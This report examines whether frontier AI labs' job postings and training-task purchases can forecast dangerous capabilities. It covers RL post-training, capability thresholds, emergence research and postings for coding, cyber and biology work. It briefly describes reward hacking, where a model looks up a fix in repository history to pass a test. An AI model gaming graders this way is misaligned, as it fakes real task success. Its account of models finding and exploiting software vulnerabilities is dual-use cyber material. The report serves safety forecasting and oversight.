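# AI labs' investment choices as early signs of dangerous capabilities

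## What does it mean to forecast a dangerous capability from a lab's investments?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies, usually called labs, build them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. A model that writes software and summarises medical papers can also acquire skills that would help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Governments, security teams and the labs want to know about such skills before models acquire them, because safeguards take time to build.

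Forecasting a dangerous capability from a lab's investments means treating the lab's hiring and spending as evidence of what its models will soon be able to do. A lab that wants a model to be good at accounting may recruit accountants and buy accounting practice tasks before the model has the skill. If labs prepare to teach models hacking or virology in the same way, an outsider who watches the preparations gets some warning. Whether labs do this depends a good deal on how they make models.

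### How a lab makes a frontier model

The work has two main phases. In the first, pretraining, engineers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, from which it gradually learns general patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

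Post-training covers the later phases of training, which shape and improve the model's skills. One technique is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples in a chosen domain. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to use the strategies that scored well.

Fixing a bug in a code repository, a folder of source code with its history, is a harmless example of how RL works. Barber and Denain, who gathered input from 18 people at labs and specialist suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, use a similar example to explain the vocabulary. The task consists of a prompt (fix the bug so that the one failing automated test passes) and a grader, the program or model that scores the attempt. The RL environment is the simulated setting, made up of the files, the operating system and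 the actions the model can take, such as reading a file, editing a function or running the code. When the model has finished editing, the grader runs the test and gives a high score if it passes or a low score if it fails.

The lab has the model try the same task many times. Suppose that 2 attempts out of 64 pass. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in those two attempts more likely. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, the model learns nothing from the task, because no attempt did better than another. Several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks to start with a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. Harder tasks can stay in the training set until the model has learned enough from easier ones to pass them occasionally.

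This kind of training mostly strengthens abilities the model already shows occasionally, so a lab that trains productively on a domain probably has a model with some ability there already. However, buying tasks does not guarantee that the model will learn the skill. In the repository example, a careless set-up may leave later versions of the code in the project's history, where the model can look up the fix instead of working it out and still pass. Practitioners call this reward hacking, and interviewees consistently named resistance to it as a mark of a good environment.

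The two phases also need different inputs. Pretraining uses vast computing power and data from a wide range of sources, so a lab's spending on it reveals little about which skills the lab is after. Post-training needs less computing power but a great deal of human labour, some of it from specialists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. This shift is the main reason to think that a lab's choices about particular domains might now help predict its future models' capabilities.

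### Dangerous capabilities and capability thresholds

A dangerous capability is a skill of an AI model that could contribute to severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual examples: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomy. Most of these also have peaceful uses. A model that can find the bug behind a failing test helps programmers, and finding a security hole takes some of the same skill.

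A capability threshold is a level of a dangerous capability at which a lab's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. At this level Anthropic promises to block dangerous exchanges with filters, exempt only trusted users, continually test those defences, and secure the model's weights against theft.

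The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. In Anthropic's example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use the model to do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. At this level, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold to a wider range of uses, and to work out with policymakers how to detect such threats early.

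These definitions describe situations in the world, and no test score corresponds to them exactly. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report of test results released with the model in July, that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1. As a precaution, the company treated Opus 5 as having passed CB-1, but it judged that the model fell short of CB-2. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but asked what higher number would have changed it.

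Labs also change their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons on May 26 to better match the threat it had in mind. A forecast that "a model will cross the biological threshold by next summer" therefore means little unless it specifies the lab and the version of the policy.

### Leading indicators and lead time

A leading indicator is something observable that tends to change before the thing being forecast. For example, applications for building permits usually rise before the number of new houses does. Lead time is the interval between when the signal becomes visible and when the capability arrives.

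Lead time depends on when an investment becomes visible to outsiders. If a lab advertises in January for engineers to write bug-fixing tasks, and its model can reliably repair failing tests by September, the advertisement gives outsiders eight months of lead time. If the lab instead buys the tasks quietly in January and a newspaper finds out in August, outsiders get only one month, even though the lab invested just as early.

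Even a good indicator does not replace judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking several indicators, including investment in computing power, to aid continuing assessment, but warns against treating them as trip wires that set off a fixed response. Investment in computing power is also a blunt signal. The study puts the cost of a frontier training run between $100 million and $1 billion. Such a run will probably improve a model in many domains at once, and its cost does not reveal which ones. Signals tied to a domain, such as a vacancy for a virologist, are narrower and therefore more interesting for forecasting a dangerous capability.

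Two other ways of anticipating capabilities are common. The first is to plot past models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and extend the trend. This method needs only public results and can forecast years ahead, but it works best for general ability and assumes that the pace of progress will hold. The pace has not quite held. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

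Labs also find prediction hard, even with their own data. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety buffer in its tests, large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of the models. In October 2024 Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently and that it had relied on rough ones instead.

The second method, testing models once they exist, gives the most direct evidence, but that evidence comes late, especially for people outside the lab. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training but publishes the system card alongside the release. Independent reviews can come even later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the outside evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that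 those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of that possibility nearly four months after July 15.

Tests can also mislead in either direction. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 was about level with the stronger Claude Mythos 5, and slightly ahead on some. A longer task then showed a large difference in usefulness that the short tests had hidden. Anthropic asked both models to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind one target but not a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second. Mowshowitz doubts that current methods would catch a sudden jump in biological skill in advance, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that unexpected capabilities are often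 discovered only after deployment.

If investment signals worked, they would fill the gap between these two methods. They could indicate a specific domain, which a general trend line cannot, and they could appear before there is a model to test. But they cannot show whether a lab will succeed, or even whether it is trying to build the capability. A lab that hires ten security researchers may still end up with a model that hacks no better than the last one, or it may have hired them to defend its own network.

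### From decision to release

How much warning an outsider gets depends on which steps in making a model leave public traces. The table follows the bug-fixing example from the first decision to the finished product.

| Step | What the lab does | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Managers decide that the next model should be better at repairing code | Usually nothing, unless an executive announces it |
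| Hiring | The lab recruits people who can write and check coding tasks | Job postings, and later the new employees' public profiles |
| Buying or building tasks | Suppliers or staff assemble repositories, failing tests and graders | Announced partnerships and some press reports; very little of the in-house work |
| Training | The model attempts the tasks and training updates its weights | Usually nothing |
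| Testing | Staff measure how often successive snapshots succeed | Results, if and when the lab publishes them |
| Release | Customers gain access | The model itself, its system card and independent tests |

In practice the steps overlap, and developers commonly alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A job posting may therefore be for a programme that is already well under way.

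Hiring and task-building are the two early steps that give outsiders domain-specific evidence. Barber and Denain cite job postings by xAI and Anthropic for people to build environments, and partnerships such as Anthropic's with Benchling, a maker of laboratory software, for biology workflows. But they also report that labs are doing more of this work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Suppliers do not always know how their products are used, so the purpose of even a confirmed sale can be uncertain.

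Release is a poor marker of when a capability arrived, because labs use their models internally first. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had developed two successors to Mythos 5 and that its staff were heavily using the stronger one (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). Measuring lead time up to the release date therefore overstates how much warning there was. Release also doesn't reveal the full capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on one underlying model. The general public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

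### Chosen skills and by-products

Forecasting a capability from a lab's investments assumes that the lab is trying to give its model that capability. Targeted training, which uses tasks chosen to improve a model in one domain, requires someone to choose the tasks and usually to pay for them. But skills also come from general capability gains, which are improvements across many domains that follow from larger models or broader training. When a skill appears that was not an explicit target, researchers call this emergence.

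The line between bug-fixing and hacking is blurred. Training on thousands of failing tests may teach a model to read unfamiliar code and work out where it breaks, and an attacker needs both abilities. A lab that pays for bug-fixing could therefore also get some hacking ability. How far skills carry over seems to vary by subject. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other capabilities.

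Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and said any cyber skill it had probably came from general gains. Yet Opus 5 did better on cyber tests than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. An observer who looked only for spending on cyber training would have had no reason to expect this. Opus 5 remained well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting the weaknesses it found, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether Mythos 5 did better because of targeted training or because it was a stronger model overall.

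How to forecast dangerous capabilities depends mainly on whether labs chose and paid to develop them or they came with general progress. If labs chose them, hiring and purchases could give warning in individual domains. If they are mostly by-products, computing budgets and benchmark trends are better indicators, and a model may learn to hack even if the lab never tried to recruit hacking experts.

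## Why might a deliberately built capability be easier to foresee than an emergent one?

The argument for watching labs' investments is that deliberately building a skill requires preparations that outsiders can see, while skills that emerge as by-products need no such preparations. This argument depends on four premises.

### The argument in four premises

The first premise is that targeted training needs people, tasks and graders. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found this when they built a collection of RL tasks for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. The tasks covered six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables. They started with about 685,000 examples and kept 92,000 after removing duplicates, faulty items and tasks of unsuitable difficulty. Of 232,000 science questions,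 they kept fewer than 4,000. They also had to design scoring methods to suit each domain, and they call the scarcity of reliable scoring and curated data a key bottleneck.

The second premise, that this work takes months, is likely true for a lab new to a domain, which has to find specialists, have them write tasks and check the tasks for loopholes. It is less likely to be true for a lab that already tests its models for the skill. Beren Millidge speculates in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic could easily turn its existing hacking tests into training environments.

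Third, the work has to leave traces. Hiring often does, and buying sometimes does, though Barber and Denain reported that labs are moving more of the work in-house. Cheng and colleagues assembled their collection from public datasets and puzzles they generated themselves, so there was no purchase to notice.

The fourth premise, that models seldom acquire the skill without these preparations, is the weakest. Quick or secret preparation gives outsiders less warning, but if a model can acquire a dangerous skill with no preparation, outsiders who see none may wrongly conclude that the skill is far off. Claude Opus 5 is already one counterexample, because it got better at hacking without specific training in it.

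The fourth premise matters when someone takes comfort from a lab showing no sign of working on a capability. It isn't needed when a lab does show signs, such as suddenly recruiting a dozen exploit developers. That is evidence about the lab's next model even if hacking skill sometimes emerges without being deliberately built.

### The case that skills come with general gains

The opposing view is that dangerous skills are mostly by-products, so they leave no domain-specific trace. The best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a model that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. They attributed the ability to general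 improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing weaknesses. If they are right, an outsider could have searched perfectly for hacking specialists and hacking tasks and found nothing.

A model's rank in one subject is a fairly good guide to its rank in others. When Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models, the median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component behind the scores, which it interprets as general capability. A second, much smaller component distinguished models that are good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and perhaps mathematics. If hacking fits this pattern, an index of general capability might predict it about as well as any sign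 specific to hacking, and the index is much easier to obtain.

Controlled experiments also show that skills carry over. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompt source and scoring method. Training on competition mathematics, which included almost no programming, raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises, from 58.5 to 82.9 percent. Training on open-ended chat raised it to 82.3 percent. Someone tracking only purchases of coding tasks would not have predicted either gain.

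It is less clear how much this proves about hacking. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a lab that buys tasks in every domain will produce models that improve in every domain, even if no skill carries over from one to another. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by controlling the training data, but they used small models, and short coding exercises are far simpler than a working attack on a browser.

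Even if we accept Anthropic's account, investment in coding may have been an indirect sign of hacking skill to come, since better coding could have produced better hacking. It would not have been a very useful sign, though, because a lab has plenty of commercial reasons to invest in coding.

### The debate over emergence

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether anyone can foresee skills that nobody aimed for. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In its graphs, performance stays close to guessing as models grow and then rises sharply past a certain size. For instance, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family could barely do three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), and Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that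 nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and noted that pretraining had not explicitly included the tasks.

Experts could misjudge what a model needs to gain an ability. For example, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general design, by scaling it up to 540 billion parameters.

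In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model gets each token, a word or piece of a word, right with probability p, and the answer is L tokens long. If the test counts only perfect answers, accuracy is roughly p^L, treating the tokens as independent. If it counts mistakes instead, the expected number is L × (1 − p). With answers five tokens long, steady improvement looks like this:

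| Chance of getting each token right | Perfect answers | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The underlying skill improves by the same amount with each row. The number of mistakes falls evenly, but the share of perfect answers starts near zero and then rises sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted mistakes instead of perfect answers, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. They also found, by using many more test questions, that even the smaller models did better than chance. They then reviewed the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent appeared under two scoring methods, both of which give no credit for a partly right answer.

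The danger from a model could still rise abruptly even if its skill at each step of an attack improves gradually. An attack that requires five steps fails if any step fails, much as a five-token answer is wrong if any token is wrong, and a half-finished attack may do no damage. But a lab that measured each step separately would have a chance of foreseeing the rise.

Later studies found that scoring does not fully explain emergent abilities. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of size. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a particular level, whichever kind of metric they used. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights.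 The models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, even under a continuous metric.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same kind of randomness through training. The researchers studied five sizes of Pythia, a public family of models, with ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated string. Some of the smallest models never learned it, and the others learned it abruptly at widely varying points. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The cause seems to lie in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. When the researchers copied the relevant attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, most of the skill appeared at once.

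The largest of those models had only 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the skill was more reliable in larger models, so we shouldn't assume that frontier models are equally erratic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported cases of emergence.

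Most of this debate has been about whether skills appear abruptly, but the case for watching investments depends on whether labs build those skills deliberately. A skill that nobody targeted may still improve smoothly, and a trend line will then forecast it well enough that job postings add little. Investment signals are most useful when a skill would depart from the trend because a lab decided to work on it.

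### Forecasting emergence during training

If labs could forecast emergent skills, deliberately built ones would lose some of their advantage in being easier to foresee. Snell and colleagues published one forecasting method in 2024. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning on a task makes the skill emerge in less capable models than it otherwise would, with the size of the shift depending on the amount of fine-tuning data. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers can use this relationship to predict, from small models alone, whether a skill will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

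Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead tried to predict when induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, would appear within a single training run. If A came before B earlier in the text, a model with this skill should predict B when A appears again. Earlier research had shown that models first develop a simpler component, the previous-token head, which links each token to the one before it. Howe used the strength of this component as an early signal of induction.

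In the main experiment, Howe trained 30 two-layer language models on an artificial language, with identical settings apart from the random seed. Induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The signal came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15 percent of training. Models that showed the signal earlier also acquired induction earlier (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on overall training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, by which time the jump was practically under way.

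Howe then fixed the rule and used it to predict a 300-step window in which induction would appear in each new model. Induction appeared within the window in all 10 runs of a wider model, and in 9 out of 10 runs on a different artificial language. These were real forecasts, whereas *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nearly all other evidence for early warnings inside models is retrospective, meaning that researchers study the finished skill and then look back through saved versions of the model for signs of it.

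To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 models that could not acquire induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed a "trap" language in which the previous-token head was useful for another reason. In that language, the signal gave a false alarm in all 10 models that could not learn induction. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required that the model's copying had begun to improve slightly. In models that could learn induction in the trap language, the combined signal appeared a median of 1,900 steps before the skill. Job postings for defensive security staff could cause similar false alarms.

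Howe's experiments were much smaller than a frontier lab's. Howe ran them on a single consumer graphics card, and the largest public models in the study had about a billion parameters. The study covers one skill, whose precursor was already known, and Howe acknowledges that most worrying capabilities have no known precursor. Frontier labs also train each large model only once, so they have no comparison models in which the skill is blocked. A change in training methods can also disrupt the timing.

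In Howe's experiments, the alarm typically came 84 percent of the way to the skill's appearance. If the same proportion held for a skill that emerged on day 100 of a frontier training run, the alarm would come around day 84, and only people inside the lab would see it. Sixteen days could be enough to pause training or prepare tests, but it would do little for a government or a hospital's security team, which might get months of warning from a job posting. Forecasts of this kind therefore narrow the gap in how easily built and emergent skills can be foreseen, but more for labs than for everyone else.

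### A simple model of the two sources of skill

Both views can be partly right, because a model's skill in a domain can come from two sources at once. As an illustration only, we can add them:

skill in a domain = transfer from general capability + effect of targeted training

Skill in the domain is t × G + E, where G is general capability, t is the share of it that carries over to the domain, and E is the effect of targeted training. To use invented numbers, suppose that a skill of 50 points is dangerous, that general capability rises from 50 to 60 from one model to the next, and that targeted training would add 35 points.

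| | High transfer (t = 0.9) | Low transfer (t = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, no targeted training | 45 | 15 |
| New model, no targeted training | 54 | 18 |
| New model with targeted training | 89 | 53 |

If transfer is high, the new model becomes dangerous even though the lab has spent nothing on the domain. An observer who relied on investments would miss this, while one who followed the general trend would have a good chance of catching it. If transfer is low, the model becomes dangerous only because the lab chose to target the domain. The general trend would suggest a harmless gain of three points, so the observer who relied on investments would be more likely to foresee the danger.

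Investments can be informative in the high-transfer case too. Targeted training would already have taken the old model to 80 points, so signs of such training should make us expect the danger a generation sooner. If we see no signs, that is a reason to expect no danger yet when transfer is low, but we can infer very little from it when transfer is high.

Experiments suggest that transfer differs by domain. Cheng and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 tasks from one domain at a time and tested them on all six domains. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on a different domain, but made meaningful progress on logic puzzles, program outputs and tables only when trained on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining data, which contains much more mathematics, code and science than material from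 the other three domains. They did not test hacking. Its heavy overlap with coding would suggest that it also improves with training in other domains, but writing a reliable exploit may need techniques that are rare in ordinary code.

The sum is too simple in at least two ways. The effect of targeted training depends on general capability, because a model learns nothing from RL on tasks it always fails. The hacking tasks a lab buys might therefore do nothing for a weak model but help a stronger one a great deal, so old investments could suddenly start to have an effect. Training in one domain can also make a model worse in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped models solve puzzles but often made them worse at coding.

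### Why easily checked skills respond to training

The size of the targeted effect also varies, partly because some work is easier for a grader to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, published on his website, Jason Wei, lead author on the 2022 emergence paper, states the rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He treats being able to check solutions as equivalent to being able to build a reinforcement learning environment.

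Wei lists five conditions that make it easier to train a model on a task. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked from worse to better. A model can then make many attempts and learn something from each. Sudoku meets most of these conditions, since a puzzle is slow to solve but trivial to check. Designing a new diet doesn't, because anyone can propose one in a sentence but finding out whether it works takes years.

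Code and mathematics do well by this standard because programs can be run against tests and many mathematical answers can be compared with a key. Parts of hacking do too. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety bugs, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, partly because they are easy to verify. An automatic tool detects the error when it happens. The team sent 112 reports from an earlier model to the makers of Firefox, and every one proved to be a real bug. The team also graded crashes on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to complete control of the program, which provides the ranking that Wei's fifth condition requires. The team used these checks to test models, but the same checks could serve as graders in training.

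*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, helps explain why dangerous capabilities have advanced faster in cyber than in biology or nuclear weapons. Training favours skills that are easy to validate, and cyber operations take place entirely on computers. The second point matters as much as the first, because a model can practise an entire cyberattack but cannot grow a virus.

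Wei supports his rule by noting that AI has solved most benchmarks so far and that most of them are easy to check. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as he says, hard-to-check tests have difficulty becoming popular, so the record contains few tasks on which the rule could have failed.

In experiments by Yin and colleagues, however, the choice of training prompts hardly mattered for easily checked skills, although RL improved those skills a great deal. The model scored 79.2 percent on a standard mathematics test after training on chat alone, with a grader that was never given a correct answer, and 79.8 percent after training on mathematics. Mathematics training had a clearer advantage only on the hardest competition problems, at 14.3 percent against 11.7. Training choices mattered more for conversation, where the win rate on one test of open-ended answers ranged from 29.9 to 61.2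 percent depending on the prompts and the grader.

Checkability can therefore help predict where investment will produce progress, and anyone can judge it before a lab spends anything. It doesn't help predict when, however, and the skills that are easy to check may also be the ones most likely to improve without targeted investment. Investment in domains that are hard to check may be a clearer signal. Wei notes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or writing thorough tests. A lab that hires specialists to do this in a domain with no good graders is probably paying for progress that it doesn't expect otherwise.

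## What do job postings reveal?

To attract suitable applicants, labs have to describe the jobs they want to fill, which they do on their careers pages. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) uses these pages to infer the strategies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It groups the roles open in early March 2026 by function and product, and compares some groups' shares of the total with those of a year earlier.

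The clearest change was in sales and related jobs, which grew from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's openings over the year and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's, becoming the largest category at both companies. Much of the growth came from openings for technical staff who help customers adopt AI. Research made up only 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 percent of its list, which implies roughly 700 openings in all and about 50 in research.

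Most of a lab's postings are unrelated to what its next model will be able to do. Research's share of postings can also mislead, because a surge in sales hiring lowers it even if the lab is recruiting more researchers than before. Anyone looking for signs of a dangerous capability has to find a few dozen relevant listings and read them closely.

### New bets and existing products

Denain and Hutcheson found postings most informative when a lab was starting something new. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device. One was for an engineer to build the imaging system of a battery-powered portable product, another was for a researcher to run AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom chips. They inferred that the product was a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. OpenAI also had 21 chip openings, while Anthropic, which was not designing its own chips, had none.

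Postings were less informative about existing products. Anthropic had five openings to improve its coding tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI had ten for Codex, a competing tool, but it is hard to tell whether these jobs involve building something new or extending an existing feature. A software company always needs more software engineers, but it has little reason to recruit a camera engineer unless it is planning something with a camera.

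Job postings are harder to interpret when the capability in question is dangerous. A lab that hires security specialists may want them to teach a model to write exploits, which would improve a product it already sells, but it also needs them to defend its own systems. A posting for a virologist stands out more, since AI labs don't usually study viruses, but the lab may want a virologist to stop its model from helping with dangerous ones. The duties in the job description are therefore better evidence of the lab's plans than the expertise required.

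Another limit is that job postings often show that a company is doing something but not how much of it. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found this in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Epoch AI's follow-up on six Chinese companies. ByteDance, for example, wanted an engineer to speed up its models on Nvidia chips, and in another posting gave priority to applicants who knew Chinese alternatives. It was evidently using Nvidia chips and exploring the alternatives, but the postings gave no quantities. Similarly, an advertisement for someone to build hacking tasks would not reveal whether a lab planned to train on a hundred of them or a hundred thousand.

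Wu and colleagues could compare some of their inferences with financial reports. Most of Z.ai's sales and marketing openings involved selling to businesses, and it earned 73.7 percent of its 2025 revenue by running models on customers' infrastructure. MiniMax mostly sought marketing staff, and about 70 percent of its revenue came from consumer products. This agreement is reassuring but shows only that postings reflect a company's current business. Neither study checked whether postings had predicted what a lab released later.

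### The jobs closest to training

A few of the openings in the March study were for people who prepare the material that models train on. Anthropic's Environment Scaling team builds RL environments, and its goal, according to the job advertisement *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling*, is to improve the company's public models for "novel verticals and use cases". According to a copy of the advertisement on The Rundown AI's jobs site, the new employee would choose valuable tasks, design the reward signals, manage outside suppliers and measure how much the model improved.

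Anthropic's Universes team works on long, complex tasks in highly realistic settings. Its job posting *Research Engineer, Universes* describes environments that "go far beyond what models can do today". Such environments may be of little use until models can occasionally succeed in them, so the posting could give fairly early warning of new capabilities.

OpenAI was recruiting for a Synthetic RL team, which develops ways for models to learn from playing against themselves, from simulators and from machine-generated feedback. If these methods work well, the lab may need fewer human specialists to teach its models a new skill, and so leave fewer signs of what they are learning.

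xAI had 27 openings for human data work, while the other three labs had no dedicated openings for human labellers. Denain and Hutcheson do not conclude that the others do without such labour. They think those labs outsource it or make the hiring less visible. The contrast between 27 and zero is therefore mainly evidence about who employs the labellers.

### How to read a posting for targeted training

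These postings show that labs are investing in training, but most give no indication of which skills will improve. To judge whether a posting is evidence of targeted training, it helps to ask three things:

- Does the job concern a particular domain?
- Will the new employee build environments, tasks or graders?
- Will the work go into production training runs, the runs that produce the models a lab releases?

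Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) is a good posting to practise on because it is well known that Anthropic trains its models to code. The domain is software engineering, from writing and testing code to shipping it. The engineer will design RL environments and coding tasks, and build the "reward signals and verifiers" that define good code. Anthropic also says its RL teams work with the production training team to bring their research into deployed models. The answer to all three questions is yes, as it is for Anthropic's Cybersecurity RL posting.

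The table applies the questions to the Environment Scaling posting and three others from Anthropic: *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator*, *Research Scientist, Life Sciences* (2026) and *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Horizons)*.

| Posting | Particular domain? | Builds environments or graders? | Goes into released models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code RL | Yes: software engineering | Yes | Yes |
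| Virtual Collaborator | Yes: office work, including finance | Yes | Yes, in step with product features |
| Life Sciences | Yes: biology | In the introduction, but not in the list of duties | Probably |
| Horizons | Several: coding, computer use, mathematics | Yes | Yes |
| Environment Scaling | No | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic is unusually explicit in its Virtual Collaborator posting. It writes that much knowledge work "requires targeted training on real organizational data and workflows", and gives creating financial models as one example. An outsider who read the posting could reasonably expect Claude to get better at spreadsheets.

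The Life Sciences posting, which Anthropic published on June 2, 2026, is harder to interpret. In the introduction, the company says it wants to make Claude a "superhuman" research assistant and promises work on post-training and RL environments. But the listed duties are mostly building software tools, designing benchmarks, developing product features and talking to customers. The posting could be for a major training effort in biology or for a product team, so it is some evidence of targeted training, but weaker evidence than the Code RL posting.

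The Horizons posting covers so many domains that it mainly suggests general capability gains. It also shows how a posting's date can mislead. Anthropic credits the Horizons team with improving the coding of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in 2024 and early 2025, and lists code generation among the team's areas of work. The Code RL posting dates from June 11, 2026, so measuring lead time from it would place the start of the effort more than a year too late.

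### Builders, testers and safeguard staff

A lab can hire the same expert to build a skill into a model, to test for it or to guard against its misuse. The Code RL engineer would build skills. Testers measure what models can do, often to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. For instance, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* sought engineers to build automated systems that check whether models are safe to release. Safeguards staff write rules about misuse, detect it and stop it. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 such openings at Anthropic in July, including one for an enforcement analyst specialising in radiological and nuclear harms.

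Safeguard jobs can sound like weapons work. In March, Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for chemical weapons experts. Anthropic's opening was for a policy manager to work on how AI systems handle information about chemical weapons and explosives. A company spokesperson told Axios that such titles name the exact harm to help recruit the right people. Titles for jobs building AI capabilities tend to name the useful side of a field, as in "Life Sciences". A search for alarming words would therefore find mostly safeguard jobs and could miss the capability jobs altogether.

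Salaries don't reliably separate the groups either. Anthropic offered $500,000 to $850,000 for the Code RL job and $245,000 to $285,000 for the chemical weapons policy manager, but only $300,000 to $320,000 for the Life Sciences researcher.

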